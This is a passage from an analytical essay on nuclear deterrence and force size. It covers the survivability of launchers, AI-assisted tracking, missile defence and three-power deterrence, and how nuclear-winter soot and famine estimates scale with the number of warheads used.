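where D is the number of missiles needed for unacceptable damage. The same condition, with A and B exchanged, must hold for B to deter A. Taking D = 100 and f = 0.5 for both sides gives the following ranges.

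| A's missiles | Fewest missiles with which B deters A | Most missiles B can have and still be deterred by A |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 200 | 200 |
| 300 | 250 | 400 |
| 1,000 | 600 | 1,800 |
| 5,000 | 2,600 | 9,800 |

On a graph with one state's missiles on each axis, these ranges form a widening wedge, which Intriligator and Brito called the cone of mutual deterrence. With 300 missiles each, either side could upset the balance by adding a little over 100, but with 1,000 each, it would have to add more than 800. Large forces therefore make breakout harder, and they also protect against improvements in enemy missiles. If f rose from 0.5 to 0.8, a side with 300 missiles facing 300 would keep only 60 after an attack, too few to deter, while a side with 1,000 facing 1,000 would keep 200. Kugler and Zagare (1990), in *The Long-Term Stability of Deterrence*, describe this surplus as a cushion against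 technological breakthroughs.

When both forces are small, near the bottom corner of the graph, neither side can deter the other and each has a strong reason to strike first. Disarmament that moved two states from the cone into this region would make war more likely. In *Can Arms Races Lead to the Outbreak of War?*, Intriligator and Brito (1984) concluded that the growth of American and Soviet forces in the 1960s and 1970s had reduced the chance of war and provided insurance against improvements in weapons. They estimated that the superpowers entered the cone in about 1974.

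The model does not imply that states should build without limit. Using a later model, Fearon (2011) found in *Arming and Arms Races* that two equally placed states could stop at the lowest level of arms where a sudden build-up would no longer give either enough advantage to attack.

### What the argument assumes

The case for larger forces assumes that both sides build. If only one does, it has more warheads to aim at the same number of targets. The case also assumes that the two sides have similar weapons and that f, the number of enemy missiles each missile is expected to destroy, is below 1. If f is above 1, equal forces of any size leave both sides unsafe, because either could disarm the other without using its whole force. Multiple warheads can raise f above 1 and so eliminate the cone of force sizes at which both sides are safe.

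In *Arms Races and War Initiation*, Mayer (1986) tried several alternatives to Intriligator and Brito's assumptions about how nuclear wars begin and proceed. In most of his versions, arms races were unlikely to produce a stable peace. Near-complete disarmament was still dangerous if security depended on retaliation, but mutual cuts to moderate levels did not raise the chance of war and could well lower it. In at least one version, mutual deterrence might be impossible at any level of weapons. Mayer's main objection was that small changes in the assumptions reversed the policy advice.

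The model also fits history poorly. It predicts great danger while one side can disarm the other, yet the United States did not attack the Soviet Union in the years before 1974. Intriligator and Brito could answer that the United States had no wish to attack because it was content with the existing order. Kugler and Zagare reply that this does not explain why the Soviet Union left China's small arsenal alone when the two were close to war. They argue that the best explanation left within the model is luck. A more natural explanation is that governments need a motive for nuclear war as well as an opportunity. That weakens the warning against small arsenals, but it also makes the peace after 1974 little evidence for the benefits of large ones.

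Finally, the model assumes that rational leaders control their forces and fire only after weighing the costs. Accidents and some deliberate strategies don't fit this assumption. During the Berlin crisis of 1961, Schelling advised President Kennedy that any nuclear strikes should aim to raise the risk of general war until Soviet leaders backed down. Gavin points out that this advice conflicts with the pursuit of stability in *Strategy and Arms Control*. Paul Nitze, a senior Pentagon official at the time, later objected that if one side used three weapons, the other would reply with six, then the first with twelve, until one side launched a full first strike to use whatever advantage it had left. A large second-strike force makes a full first strike less attractive, but it doesn't prevent the smaller strikes that lead up to it.

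### When many launchers fail together

The formula's weakest assumption is that each launcher survives or is destroyed independently of the others. Suppose an enemy has a 90 percent chance of finding any one missile submarine. If it has to find each one separately, it has a 53 percent chance of finding all of a fleet of six and a 28 percent chance of finding all of a fleet of twelve. If it relies instead on a single new detection method that works on every submarine or on none, the chance of finding them all is 90 percent for both fleets. For a fleet of a given size, the expected number of survivors is the same in both cases, but building more submarines reduces the chance of total loss only when the enemy has to find each one separately.

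According to Press, the United States at times followed every Soviet missile submarine at sea during the Cold War, and the Soviet Union often did not know how exposed its submarines were. More submarines of the same noisy design would have given the Americans more work but would not have restored the secrecy the force depended on. Sinking a submarine also destroys all its warheads, so a British submarine on patrol with 48 warheads counts as one launcher in the formula.

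A more varied force gives a state some protection against unforeseen weaknesses. If its submarines, silos and mobile missiles each have an independent 10 percent chance of being completely disabled by such a weakness, the chance of losing all three is 0.1 percent. Press therefore recommends combining hardened launchers with mobile ones. This combination also makes an attack harder to time, because hunting for mobile launchers may take long enough to warn the defender that a strike on its silos is coming.

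Having different types of launcher helps less if they all depend on the same command system. The Nautilus Institute's *NC3 and Crisis Instability* argues that technological change has made nuclear command, control and communications especially vulnerable. A submarine that survives but receives no order adds nothing to retaliation unless its crew is authorized to fire without one.

Correlated failure can hurt the attacker too. A design fault in its missiles' guidance or fuses could save hundreds of silos at once, and no government has tested a full-scale attack on another's silos. Schelling suggested in 1960 that the superpowers might make use of this doubt by banning tests of large weapons, which would keep each other from learning enough to predict how a surprise attack on underground missiles would go.

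### Lieber and Press, and the replies

Lieber and Press have argued for two decades that arsenals are becoming easier to destroy. *Speaking of nuclear primacy* (2006), a response to one of their early articles, summarises their claim that the United States would soon be able to destroy every Russian strategic launcher in a first strike. A review of their later work by ISSF, a forum for security scholars, quotes a more careful claim that the United States "could conceivably disarm" the long-range arsenals of Russia or China.

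Lieber and Press argued in 2017, according to the Belfer Center brief, that states have protected their weapons by hardening them, hiding them and having a lot of them. Greater accuracy has undermined hardening, sensors are undermining hiding, and governments have given up much of the protection of numbers through arms control. Lieber and Press conclude that further cuts could be destabilising.

Comparing the number of attacking warheads with the number of targets is a better guide to what survives for silos than for mobile launchers, which can move before the warheads arrive. Suppose an attacker fires at a mobile launcher and then loses sight of it. If the launcher can drive at 40 kilometres an hour in any direction, after 20 minutes it could be anywhere in an area of about 560 square kilometres. If one warhead wrecks vehicles within three kilometres, the attacker needs at least 20 warheads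 to cover that area. A missile that arrives in 10 minutes cuts that minimum to five, because the area grows with the square of the delay. Roads and terrain would narrow the search, but the defender can still gain a lot by moving at the right time.

Decoys work in a similar way. An attacker with 800 warheads can aim two at each of 400 launchers and destroy all but 16. If the defender adds 1,200 convincing decoys but no nuclear weapons, the attacker has enough warheads for only half of the 1,600 possible targets, and about 240 real launchers survive. But if the attacker learns to recognise the decoys, it can again destroy all but 16.

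Snyder, Pelopidas and colleagues (2018) debated the 2017 argument in *New Era or New Error?*, published in the same journal. Press himself thinks secure deterrence is still possible and that states can build survivable forces without a major expansion, but that they have to work harder at it. He also concedes that outsiders cannot measure exactly how vulnerable any arsenal is at a given moment, so his broad claim about the direction of change is easier to defend than any figure for a particular force.

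He also explains why equal cuts to nuclear forces are less reassuring than they used to be. Such cuts once reduced the weapons an enemy could attack with as well as the targets it could hit. But accurate conventional weapons can now attack some nuclear forces too, and nuclear treaties usually don't limit those weapons. Suppose a state has 300 conventional missiles, each with a 50 percent chance of destroying a silo. Against 1,000 silos, they could destroy about 150 and leave about 850. If a treaty cut the silos to 100, the state could fire three missiles at each one and leave about 12.

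### Using AI to find hidden launchers

Artificial intelligence could make concealment harder by sorting through more data than human analysts can handle. Press describes radar satellites that can follow moving vehicles, long-endurance drones, ground sensors that pick up sound and vibration, and uncrewed vessels that hunt submarines. Software can combine their data and look for patterns in patrol routes, communications and stops. He criticises analysts who test each new sensor alone and find it inadequate, because the United States tracked Soviet forces by combining many kinds of sensor and practising for years.

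Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, agree that machine learning could help find mobile missiles and submarines, but stress that a disarming strike needs their positions in real time. They also describe how false data can make image-recognition systems give wrong answers with high confidence, which would help a defender who uses decoys. Press acknowledges this dispute, but notes that even sceptics expect commanders to become less confident that their forces are safe. That loss of confidence can encourage early launch or a build-up, even if the enemy's tracking system would not have worked.

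*Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, a qualitative study by pimpale, considers a surprise attack by the United States or China in the 2030s. Russia and China keep their mobile missiles in garrisons during peacetime, so an attacker who gave no warning would know where they were. Only a few submarines at sea would be hidden. An alert would send the missile launchers onto the roads, where the attacker would need a large satellite network to track them. How many launchers survive therefore depends more on how many are hidden on the day of the attack than on how many the state owns.

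In this scenario, AI gives the attacker its advantage by speeding up weapons research and making satellites and interceptors cheaper. Pimpale estimates that a country with a sufficient lead would need another two to five years to build the necessary forces, and expects extensive automation of software and design work in the mid-2030s. Software automation may come sooner, since AI systems already often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. But Pimpale recognises that experiments, factories and rocket launches would still take time. Rivals could use that time to build tunnels, disperse their launchers or raise their alert levels. The argument shows how an AI lead might threaten several kinds of launcher at once. It is much less convincing as evidence that an attacker would trust the attack to work, since nobody can rehearse the whole attack and one overlooked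 submarine could destroy several cities.

Press describes a disagreement about how certain retaliation must be to deter an attack. Optimists think a small chance of losing a few cities will deter almost any government from attacking. Pessimists want retaliation to be assured even against a desperate enemy in the middle of a war. Nearly all nuclear-armed states have planned as pessimists, so they may respond to better sensors long before a disarming strike becomes a reasonable risk.

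### Missile defence

Defences against nuclear missiles reduce the number of surviving warheads that reach their targets. If a share L gets through, and each launcher carries one warhead, the expected number delivered is

L × M × (1 − p)ⁿ.

In May 2025, President Trump announced Golden Dome, a missile defence for the whole United States that would include interceptors in orbit. The existing system is far smaller. Pimpale counts 44 American interceptors, each with a 55 percent chance of success, and calls the system grossly inadequate for stopping the weapons that survive a first strike.

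The value of missile defence after a first strike depends on how many warheads survive. If 160 remain, 44 interceptors would destroy about 24 on average, and 136 would get through. If 16 remain, the defender can fire two or three interceptors at each, and about two would get through. A defence that is almost useless against a large arsenal could therefore matter a good deal after an attack on a small one. But if 16 missiles survived with four warheads each, the defender would face 64 warheads, and about 40 would get through. Decoys would raise that number.

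Press thinks defences are improving enough to "mop up" a few survivors. New American naval radars are 35 times as sensitive as earlier ones, so each defensive site can protect a larger area. Their longer range also gives the defender time to fire, see whether the shot hit, and fire again only if it missed. If each shot had a 55 percent chance of hitting and time were unlimited, the defender would need an average of 29 interceptors to destroy 16 warheads, but a real attack would leave time for only a few shots.

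An orbital defense needs many more interceptors, because most of them are over the wrong part of the earth at any moment. Pimpale considers a constellation of 100,000. If 2 percent of them were within reach of a missile field, 2,000 would be available. At one interceptor per missile, the defender would need 50 more interceptors in orbit for every missile the enemy added to that field. Pimpale expects AI to make such a constellation affordable, but AI might also make missiles and decoys cheaper.

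Opponents of missile defence worry most about how a rival would respond. If a defence stops 90 percent of the warheads that survive a first strike, the rival needs ten times as many surviving warheads to do the same damage. In Intriligator and Brito's model, a state with an effective defence leaves the cone of mutual deterrence, because retaliation no longer deters it. Kugler and Zagare add that if both sides had such defences, neither could use nuclear threats to prevent a large conventional war. The same reasoning supported the 1972 treaty that limited American and Soviet defences.

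Supporters can answer that a modest defence protects against a small attack or an accidental launch without threatening a large arsenal. Lieber and Press also argue in the Belfer Center brief that being able to limit damage could deter an enemy from starting a conventional war, and would save lives if deterrence failed. But a system small enough not to alarm Russia may still look threatening to a country with only a few dozen missiles.

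Interceptors that defended silos instead of cities would help more missiles survive a first strike. In the first example, stopping half the incoming warheads would lower p from 0.8 to 0.4, and 144 of the 400 silos would survive instead of 16. Schelling recognised in 1960 that defences of this kind could make retaliatory forces safer. The effect of interceptors on stability therefore depends on what they protect as well as how many there are.

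### Two large nuclear rivals

Nearly all the theory behind these calculations concerns two states. *Double deterrence* (Zagare, 2023) considers a defender with two challengers. Many American strategists now see the United States in that position, with Russia and China as the challengers. Lieber and Press use the term "nuclear tripolarity" for an order with three leading nuclear powers instead of two, China being the newcomer. *Averting AI Armageddon* (2025), a report from the American think tank CNAS, describes this order as more volatile than the old one.

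When three states have nuclear weapons, the worst case for each is a joint attack by the other two. Suppose each state has 1,000 single-warhead missiles, and each warhead has a 0.8 probability of destroying the missile it targets. An attack by one state using all its missiles would leave the victim with 200, but an attack by both would leave it with 40. If the other two stayed at 1,000, the victim could raise the number surviving a joint attack to 200 by building up to about 1,440 missiles. If they matched every increase, all three would need 5,000 before each could count on 200 surviving. A limited increase can therefore look sufficient to the state making it but start an arms race that leaves all three with far more missiles.

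The likelihood of a joint Russian and Chinese first strike on the United States matters as much as the number of American weapons that would survive it. Russia and China would have to trust each other with the timing, and both would be exposed to retaliation from any surviving American submarines. A more plausible worry is that the United States might use much of its arsenal in a war with one rival and have too little left to deter the other.

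The size of the reserve the United States needs depends on what its planners intend to attack. If 200 delivered warheads are enough to threaten one rival's cities and economy, 400 are enough for two. If they plan counterforce attacks instead, with two warheads per silo, every new Russian or Chinese silo adds two to the number of warheads the United States must have left after a first strike. If only one in five American warheads survives, it has to own ten more for each new silo. Three equal powers that all planned this way could never have enough, because each would need more surviving warheads than any of them owned.

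Lieber and Press (2023), in *US Strategy and Force Posture for an Era of Nuclear Tripolarity*, attribute part of the pressure to build more weapons to the US refusal to target civilian populations and infrastructure. Under that policy, retaliation means destroying hundreds of hardened military sites, which they say requires a large nuclear arsenal and will probably lead to a three-way arms race. Writers for the National Institute for Public Policy reply in its *Proceedings* (2023) that Russia and China expanded their arsenals well before the current US modernisation, so US targeting cannot be driving the race. They also expect that threatening cities would weaken deterrence and force the United States to buy much larger conventional forces.

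The order of events is weaker evidence than it seems, because Russia and China could have been reacting to earlier American improvements in accuracy and missile defence, or to improvements they expected. But the order still counts against the idea that American restraint alone would stop them. The United States can probably deter two rivals from attacking its own territory without matching their combined number of warheads, if enough of its submarines survive and it does not try to destroy every silo. The case for more warheads is stronger if it also wants to limit damage in a war with both.

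The three governments have made little progress toward agreeing on limits. Kimball wrote in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (September 2026) that all three were seeking to strengthen their arsenals, including by deploying more strategic weapons, and that the United States had not engaged constructively with either rival on nuclear arms since New START expired.

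## How the harm of nuclear war grows with the number of weapons used

The Pentagon's damage curve counted only deaths inside the country under attack. A nuclear war could also kill people in countries that no warhead hit, because smoke from burning cities could block sunlight around the world and ruin harvests. Johns Hopkins APL (2023), an American laboratory that does research for the military, considers the basic process well understood but notes that estimates of its severity differ. Much of the difference comes from the fires, which depend on much more than the number of warheads.

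### From warheads to soot

A nuclear explosion gives off a flash of heat that can start fires kilometres away. The blast then starts more fires by breaking gas lines and damaging equipment. If there is enough fuel and little wind, the fires can merge into a firestorm, a huge fire that draws in air from all sides and drives a column of smoke upwards. The atomic bomb caused one at Hiroshima, and conventional bombing caused others at Hamburg and Dresden.

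The smoke contains soot, or black carbon, which absorbs sunlight. Rain removes most soot from the lower atmosphere within days or weeks. Soot that reaches the stratosphere, above the weather, can stay there for years, and it may rise further as sunlight warms it. The effect of the soot therefore depends as much on its height as on its quantity. The world's wildfires release about 2 to 4 million tonnes of soot a year, not far below some estimates for a small nuclear war, but most of it stays low and soon washes out.

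The US National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review that Congress commissioned, calculates a fire's emissions by multiplying the area burned, the fuel on it, the share of the fuel that burns and the soot that each kilogram gives off. Two more terms, for the number of warheads and the height of the smoke, turn this into a formula for a war:

soot in the stratosphere = N × a × f × c × e × s,

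where N is the number of warheads that set fire to cities, a the area each one burns, f the fuel per square metre, c the share of the fuel that burns, e the soot per kilogram burned and s the share of the soot that reaches the stratosphere.

In this formula, doubling the number of warheads would double the soot if the other terms stayed the same. In practice the other terms fall as N rises, because an attacker can target the densest districts first, which leaves only suburbs for later warheads. Yield affects a, since a larger explosion ignites a larger area. The choice of target affects f and also determines whether a warhead counts in N at all, since one that explodes over a missile silo on the plains burns mostly grass.

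The fire at Hiroshima covered about 12 square kilometres, with roughly 39 kilograms of fuel per square metre. If all the fuel burned and each kilogram gave off 20 grams of soot, a hundred such fires would produce 0.9 million tonnes of soot. The atmospheric scientist Owen Toon and his colleagues used that 20-gram figure in 2019. Other researchers recommend about 8 grams for burning buildings, which would reduce the total to 0.35 million tonnes.

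Toon's group has estimated that a hundred Hiroshima-sized bombs dropped on Indian and Pakistani cities could put up to 5 million tonnes of soot into the upper atmosphere. Each fire would need about 215 kilograms of fuel per square metre to produce that much. The group assumes 11 tonnes of fuel per person, so this fuel load implies about 20,000 people per square kilometre. The densest parts of South Asian cities are that crowded, but American suburbs are far less so.

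Analysts who studied the Second World War fires concluded that a firestorm requires at least 40 kilograms of fuel per square metre, half the buildings on fire at once, wind below 3.6 metres per second and a burning area of at least 1.3 square kilometres. In one survey, American cities averaged 14 to 21 kilograms of fuel per square metre, although industrial districts had 44. Many climate studies assume that every explosion over a city starts a mass fire, which the National Academies consider unlikely. Other fires can still send smoke high into the atmosphere, and some wildfires have injected it directly into the stratosphere.

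### From soot to cooling

Climate models give fairly similar results for small amounts of soot. According to the National Academies, if 5 million tonnes entered the upper atmosphere, about 3.5 million would remain in the second year. Sunlight at the surface would fall by about 10 watts per square metre, and the global average temperature would be about 1.4 °C below normal at its lowest. Northern land would cool much more, by 2 to 8 °C in winter, because land loses heat faster than the ocean.

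The loss of sunlight is nearly proportional to the amount of soot up to about 5 million tonnes. Beyond that, each added tonne blocks less sunlight because some of the added soot sits in the shade of the rest. Small injections of soot cool the planet by about 0.27 °C per million tonnes, and at that rate 150 million tonnes would cool it by 40 °C. A climate modeller quoted by the earth science magazine Eos described a nuclear-winter simulation in which the cooling approached 10 °C after two or three years and surface sunlight fell by around 75 percent. That cooling is less than proportional to the soot, but it is still about twice the difference between today's climate and the last ice age.

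Soot would also damage the ozone layer by heating the stratosphere and changing its chemistry. One group of modellers estimated that global ozone loss would peak at 25 percent with 5 million tonnes of soot and at up to 75 percent with 150 million. Ultraviolet light at the surface would peak after several years, once the soot had thinned enough to let it through.

### Sagan's threshold

In 1983 Richard Turco, Toon, the astronomer Carl Sagan and two colleagues published the paper that made "nuclear winter" famous. In their main scenario, fires burned about 240,000 square kilometres of cities and suburbs and 500,000 of countryside, releasing 225 million tonnes of smoke, of which about 70 million were soot. In another scenario, only 100 megatons exploded, all on cities, but the cooling was still severe. Sagan concluded that climatic catastrophe had a threshold, which he put very roughly at 500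 to 2,000 strategic warheads, far fewer than either superpower had.

If Sagan was right, the fires started by a first strike could ruin the attacker even if no enemy weapon survived to retaliate. The previous section's calculations of how many weapons would survive would then matter much less. The historian Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, traces the later idea of "self-assured destruction" to Sagan's reasoning.

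The physicist Edward Teller, of the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory, called Sagan a "propagandizer". He argued that too much was uncertain to know how a nuclear war might cool the climate, but he did not deny that it could. According to Ross, larger studies later in the 1980s softened the most extreme forecasts of freezing, but still found that a war between the superpowers would be catastrophic for the climate.

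Sagan's threshold is weak because he stated it in warheads, and the amount of soot also depends on what the warheads hit. A thousand warheads on silos might produce little soot, while a few hundred on crowded cities might produce tens of millions of tonnes. The climate simulations also don't show a particular quantity of soot at which mild cooling suddenly becomes severe. But Sagan's broader point doesn't need a sharp threshold. An arsenal much smaller than those of 1983 could cause a global disaster if its owner used it to burn cities.

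The prospect of nuclear winter seems to have done little to restrain governments. Johns Hopkins APL judges that it has had very little, if any, effect on American nuclear strategy. The risk of global famine may therefore raise the expected harm of a war without making American leaders less likely to fight one. Some attackers would also be only weakly deterred by the climate effects of their own strikes, because the worst cooling might fall on other countries.

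### How many people might starve

In 2022 a team led from Rutgers University combined models of climate, crops and fisheries to estimate how many people would starve after six nuclear wars. The first five are wars between India and Pakistan, and the sixth involves attacks on the United States, Russia, China and four American allies. The last column is calculated from the team's figures.

| Warheads on cities | Yield of each (kilotons) | Soot (million tonnes) | Direct deaths (millions) | People without food after two years (millions) | People without food per warhead (millions) |
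|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 15 | 5 | 27 | 255 | 2.6 |
| 250 | 15 | 16 | 52 | 926 | 3.7 |
| 250 | 50 | 27 | 97 | 1,426 | 5.7 |
| 250 | 100 | 37 | 127 | 2,081 | 8.3 |
| 500 | 100 | 47 | 164 | 2,512 | 5.0 |
| 4,400 | 100 | 150 | 360 | 5,341 | 1.2 |

In all six modeled wars, hunger threatens at least nine times as many people as the explosions kill. Each war would meet even a strict definition of a global catastrophe. In the largest, 80 percent of the model's 6.7 billion people would have no food.

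The largest scenarios exceed what the states involved could do today or would be likely to do. India and Pakistan have about 360 warheads between them, too few for the 500-warhead scenario. In the 4,400-warhead scenario, more warheads hit cities than all nuclear-armed states together have deployed. The National Academies propose 2,000 warheads as a baseline for a large war and expect states to use about half of their arsenals, on a mix of urban and other targets.

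Harvests shrink because crops need warmth as well as light. In the smallest war, the world's harvest of major crops falls by an average of 7 percent over the first five years, a bigger drop than any since records began in 1961. The harvest falls by up to 50 percent with 47 million tonnes of soot and by about 90 percent with 150 million. The losses are greatest in the north. With 27 million tonnes, six nuclear-armed states at middle and high latitudes, including the United States, Russia and China, lose between 30 and 86 percent of their calories from major crops and fish. India and Pakistan, which fought the war, lose less than 10 percent, though the destruction of roads, ports and cities would make their real losses much larger.

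The estimates for small wars depend heavily on the assumption that all international trade in food stops. In the model, stopping trade would leave about 5 percent of the world's people, or 350 million, without enough food even if there were no war. The figure for the smallest war is lower, at 255 million, because the team assumes that people would eat half of the grain now fed to animals. That grain more than makes up for the lost harvests and leaves the world with 13.5 percent more food calories than before, but people still starve because, without trade, the food doesn't reach the countries that need it.

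Sharing food could matter even in much larger wars. With 47 million tonnes of soot, there would be enough food for everyone if people ate all the crops now fed to livestock, wasted nothing at home and divided food equally around the world. Without trade, 2.5 billion people would have none. With 150 million tonnes, no amount of sharing would feed everyone. Neither equal sharing nor a complete end to trade is likely. Governments facing poor harvests would probably restrict exports, but few would stop all trade for years while their neighbours offered oil, fertiliser or weapons in return.

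The team also left out farmers' efforts to adapt, such as planting hardier crops, and foods that need little sunlight, such as mushrooms. Other omissions, including fallout, extra ultraviolet light and shortages of fuel and fertiliser, make the estimates too optimistic. For the smallest war, the crop model also predicts smaller losses than most other crop models do. All the estimates start from an assumed amount of soot, so they can't be used to judge whether the fires would produce that much.

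### The dispute over the fires

In 2018, Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos simulated the smallest war, with a hundred 15-kiloton bombs, from the fireball to the climate, including the fires themselves. They concluded that there would be no nuclear winter. *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan* (2020) compares their work with that of Michael Mills, Toon and others, who found that such a war would cool the whole planet. The two groups disagreed about what kind of fires the bombs would start and how much soot those fires would produce.

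The disagreement is mainly about how much soot reaches the upper atmosphere, and only slightly about how the climate responds to it. When Reisner's group put 5 million tonnes of soot into the upper atmosphere in their own climate model, they got effects similar to those in earlier studies. But in their fire simulations, most of the soot stayed low enough for rain to remove it. Their most intense fires released 3.7 million tonnes, of which only about 0.8 million reached the stratosphere.

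Differences in fuel explain much of the gap. The Los Alamos group made the very pessimistic assumption that all the carbon in the burning fuel became soot. The National Academies treat this as equivalent to a kilogram of soot per kilogram of fuel, so the group's hundred fires burned only about 3.7 million tonnes of fuel. At Toon's 20 grams per kilogram, producing 5 million tonnes of soot takes 250 million tonnes of fuel, nearly 70 times as much. The group's assumption about fuel was therefore very optimistic, because fires with so much less fuel give off less heat and their smoke rises less.

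Alan Robock, Toon and Charles Bardeen objected in 2019 that the simulated fires had too little fuel to represent a dense city. Reisner's group responded by simulating heavier fuel loads, up to about 726 kilograms per square metre, which is seven times what the 1983 paper assumed for city centres. This produced a firestorm, but even with that much fuel, little soot reached great heights, which seriously challenges the famine estimates. Critics reply that the simulated smoke rises less than smoke did over real fires such as Hiroshima's.

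*Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange*, a study from Lawrence Livermore, modelled the same hundred bombs with a separate plume model and found that the amount of cooling depended on where they fell. ZME Science, a news site, reports cooling of 1 to 1.5 °C if the bombs set fire to dense urban areas, but little or none if they burned only suburbs. This supports Toon and Robock's findings for dense cities and Reisner's for places with little to burn.

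Ross thinks institutional interests have shaped the dispute. He points out that university scientists have tended to find severe cooling, while those at the weapons laboratories, which benefit from an ambitious nuclear posture, have tended to doubt it. The Livermore result is an exception, since a weapons laboratory found significant cooling. Settling the dispute will require better evidence about fuel and smoke, whatever the motives on either side.

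Some of that evidence points to less soot. Toon's 20 grams per kilogram is 2.6 times the recommended figure for burning buildings and about 40 times the average for forest fires. But most recent studies leave out the organic particles in smoke, which also block sunlight. Adding 15 million tonnes of them to 5 million tonnes of soot increased the first-year loss of sunlight by 20 percent in one study and 75 percent in another. The Australian wildfires of 2019 and 2020 showed that sunlight can lift smoke, some of which rose as high as 35 kilometres. However, those fires put at most about 0.02 million tonnes of soot into the stratosphere, about 1/250 of the amount in the smallest of the six wars.

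The National Academies found that uncertainty was greatest about the fires and how societies would respond, and recommended that modellers run their models with the same inputs and compare the results. They did not choose between the groups, run their own models or predict how their four war scenarios would affect the climate. A United Nations panel is due to publish a study in 2027.

The dispute matters most for small wars. If the estimate of 5 million tonnes of soot is ten times too high, half a million tonnes would cool the world by little more than 0.1 °C. If the estimate of 150 million tonnes is ten times too high, 15 million tonnes would still be close to the amount that leaves more than 900 million people hungry. A government could reasonably doubt that a hundred small bombs would cause a global famine, but it would be reckless to assume that thousands of warheads on cities would not.

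### The shape of the curve

At the low end of the Rutgers table, harm grows faster than the number of weapons. Increasing the number of 15-kiloton bombs from 100 to 250 multiplies the number of people without food by 3.6, though this is partly because the 250-bomb war is set later, when cities are larger. Famine also has a threshold, because a country can get by on reserves, animal feed and smaller meals after losing part of its harvest. Once these are no longer enough, every further loss leaves more people without food.

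The harm grows much more slowly at the high end. With 100-kiloton warheads, doubling the number from 250 to 500 adds about 21 percent to the number of people without food. Going from 500 to 4,400, nearly nine times as many, roughly doubles that number. By comparison, raising the yield from 15 to 100 kilotons more than doubles the number of people without food when 250 warheads are used. Most of the slowdown occurs because each warhead produces less soot on average as the number of warheads rises. At 100 kilotons, the average falls from 148,000 tonnes per warhead with 250 warheads to 34,000 with 4,400. These comparisons are rough because the largest war takes place in different countries from the smaller ones.

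If harm is proportional to Nᵇ, as in the simple formula for risk in the opening section, b is about 1.4 between the two smallest wars and about 0.35 between the two largest. In the upper range, a tenfold increase in warheads would cause a little more than twice as much hunger, so it could lower expected deaths if it cut the chance of war by somewhat more than half. In the lower range, it would have to cut that chance by a factor of about 25. The case for restraint is therefore strongest where arsenals are still small, although the estimate of b for small wars depends most on disputed assumptions about fuel and trade.

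Harm could also jump in ways that the table does not show. Cooling might expand snow and sea ice, which reflect sunlight and so cause more cooling. The National Academies cite research suggesting that a large enough injection of soot could trigger an ice age lasting centuries. Politics could also cause a jump, if a few large exporters banned food sales and others panicked. That could happen with much less soot than an ice age would require, and governments could prevent it.

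A nuclear war fought with more weapons does not always burn more cities. Matthew Gentzel argued in 2021 that states with large arsenals are more likely to aim at enemy forces, while those with few weapons aim at cities to get the most deterrence from each weapon. On that reasoning, a war in which 100 of 2,000 warheads hit cities would produce less soot than one in which all 250 warheads did. But many military targets, such as ports, airfields and command centres, are in or near cities, so attacks on enemy forces could still burn many cities.

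### Hundreds of thousands of warheads

In *Technological developments that could increase risks from nuclear weapons*, a 2023 survey for the research group Rethink Priorities, Aird and Aldred consider a future in which states could cheaply build tens of thousands or even millions of warheads. They think wars with that many warheads would be much more likely than wars with current arsenals to cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. They call the argument tentative and speculative. They also quote the researcher Carl Shulman, who considers it very unlikely that current arsenals could directly cause extinction but thinks the odds could become much higher if the problem grows.

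The largest war in the Rutgers estimates involves 4,400 warheads and 150 million tonnes of soot. After it, about 1.4 billion people would still have food. Australia does best, because its wheat harvest holds up in the model, and New Zealand also suffers less than most countries. No climate model has tested a larger war, so its effects have to be extrapolated, and the result depends on where the extra warheads would land.

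An attacker who kept using more weapons would run out of cities first. Suppose a 15-kiloton bomb burns 12 square kilometres, as at Hiroshima, and the burned area grows with the two-thirds power of the yield, as blast damage does. A 100-kiloton warhead then burns about 41 square kilometres. The table gives the number of warheads needed to cover various areas once, with no overlap and no failures.

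| Target | Approximate area (square kilometres) | 100-kiloton warheads needed |
|---|---|---|
| Cities and suburbs burned in the main 1983 scenario | 240,000 | 6,000 |
| All urban land, if it covers a million square kilometres | 1 million | 24,000 |
| The world's cropland | 16 million | 390,000 |
| All land | 149 million | 3.6 million |

The amount of fuel available limits how much soot a nuclear war can produce. If all eight billion people had 11 tonnes of combustible material each, and all of it burned at Toon's rate of 20 grams of soot per kilogram, the fires would release about 1,800 million tonnes, 12 times the largest amount in the famine study. This figure is too high, because the 11 tonnes comes from estimates for rich countries and much of the soot would not reach the stratosphere. A war that burned most of the world's cities could still be far worse than anything modelled so far.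 If 150 million tonnes of soot let through a quarter of the sunlight, 300 million tonnes would let through about a sixteenth, as long as each layer of soot absorbs the same share of the light that reaches it. However, thicker soot might clump together and fall out sooner.

Burning most of the world's cities would take tens of thousands of warheads, fewer than the world had at the Cold War peak. Adding hundreds of thousands more would produce little extra soot from cities, and forests produce much less soot for the same area. A square kilometre of temperate forest gives off about 4 tonnes, based on averages reported by the National Academies. A square kilometre of city with 40 kilograms of fuel per square metre gives off about 300 tonnes, even at the lower figure for burning buildings. A million warheads would release about 160 million tonnes of soot if each burned 41 square kilometres of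 forest, but many would burn less because the forest was wet. Nuclear winter is therefore a stronger argument against tens of thousands of warheads than for the claim that millions would be far worse.

Other kinds of harm would keep growing. Nuclear explosions create nitrogen oxides, which destroy ozone, in rough proportion to their yield. An early, simple model estimated that 6,500 megatons would remove about 17 percent of the ozone layer within a year, even without soot. A million 100-kiloton warheads have a combined yield of 100,000 megatons, about 15 times as much. Radioactive fallout also increases with yield, and explosions at ground level make it much worse nearby. The National Academies' review did not cover fallout. States could deliberately increase fallout by surrounding warheads with cobalt or other materials that become radioactive, and Aird and Aldred regard large numbers of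 such weapons as a plausible but unexamined route to a global catastrophe.

Very large arsenals might also spread the explosions widely even if nobody intended to exterminate humanity. If two rivals each hid hundreds of thousands of launchers across their territory, a counterforce attack would hit farmland and villages as well as bases, and many of the explosions would be at ground level. That could kill nearly everyone in both countries and contaminate their neighbours. Killing everyone elsewhere would still require attacks on neutral states and remote islands, or darkness and fallout severe enough to kill the people who had escaped the blasts. With millions of warheads this becomes physically possible, so Aird and Aldred are probably right that the risk of extinction would be higher. How much higher depends on whether small groups with stored food could survive several years of failed harvests,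 which nobody has modelled for a war of that size.

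## What limits how many nuclear weapons a state can build

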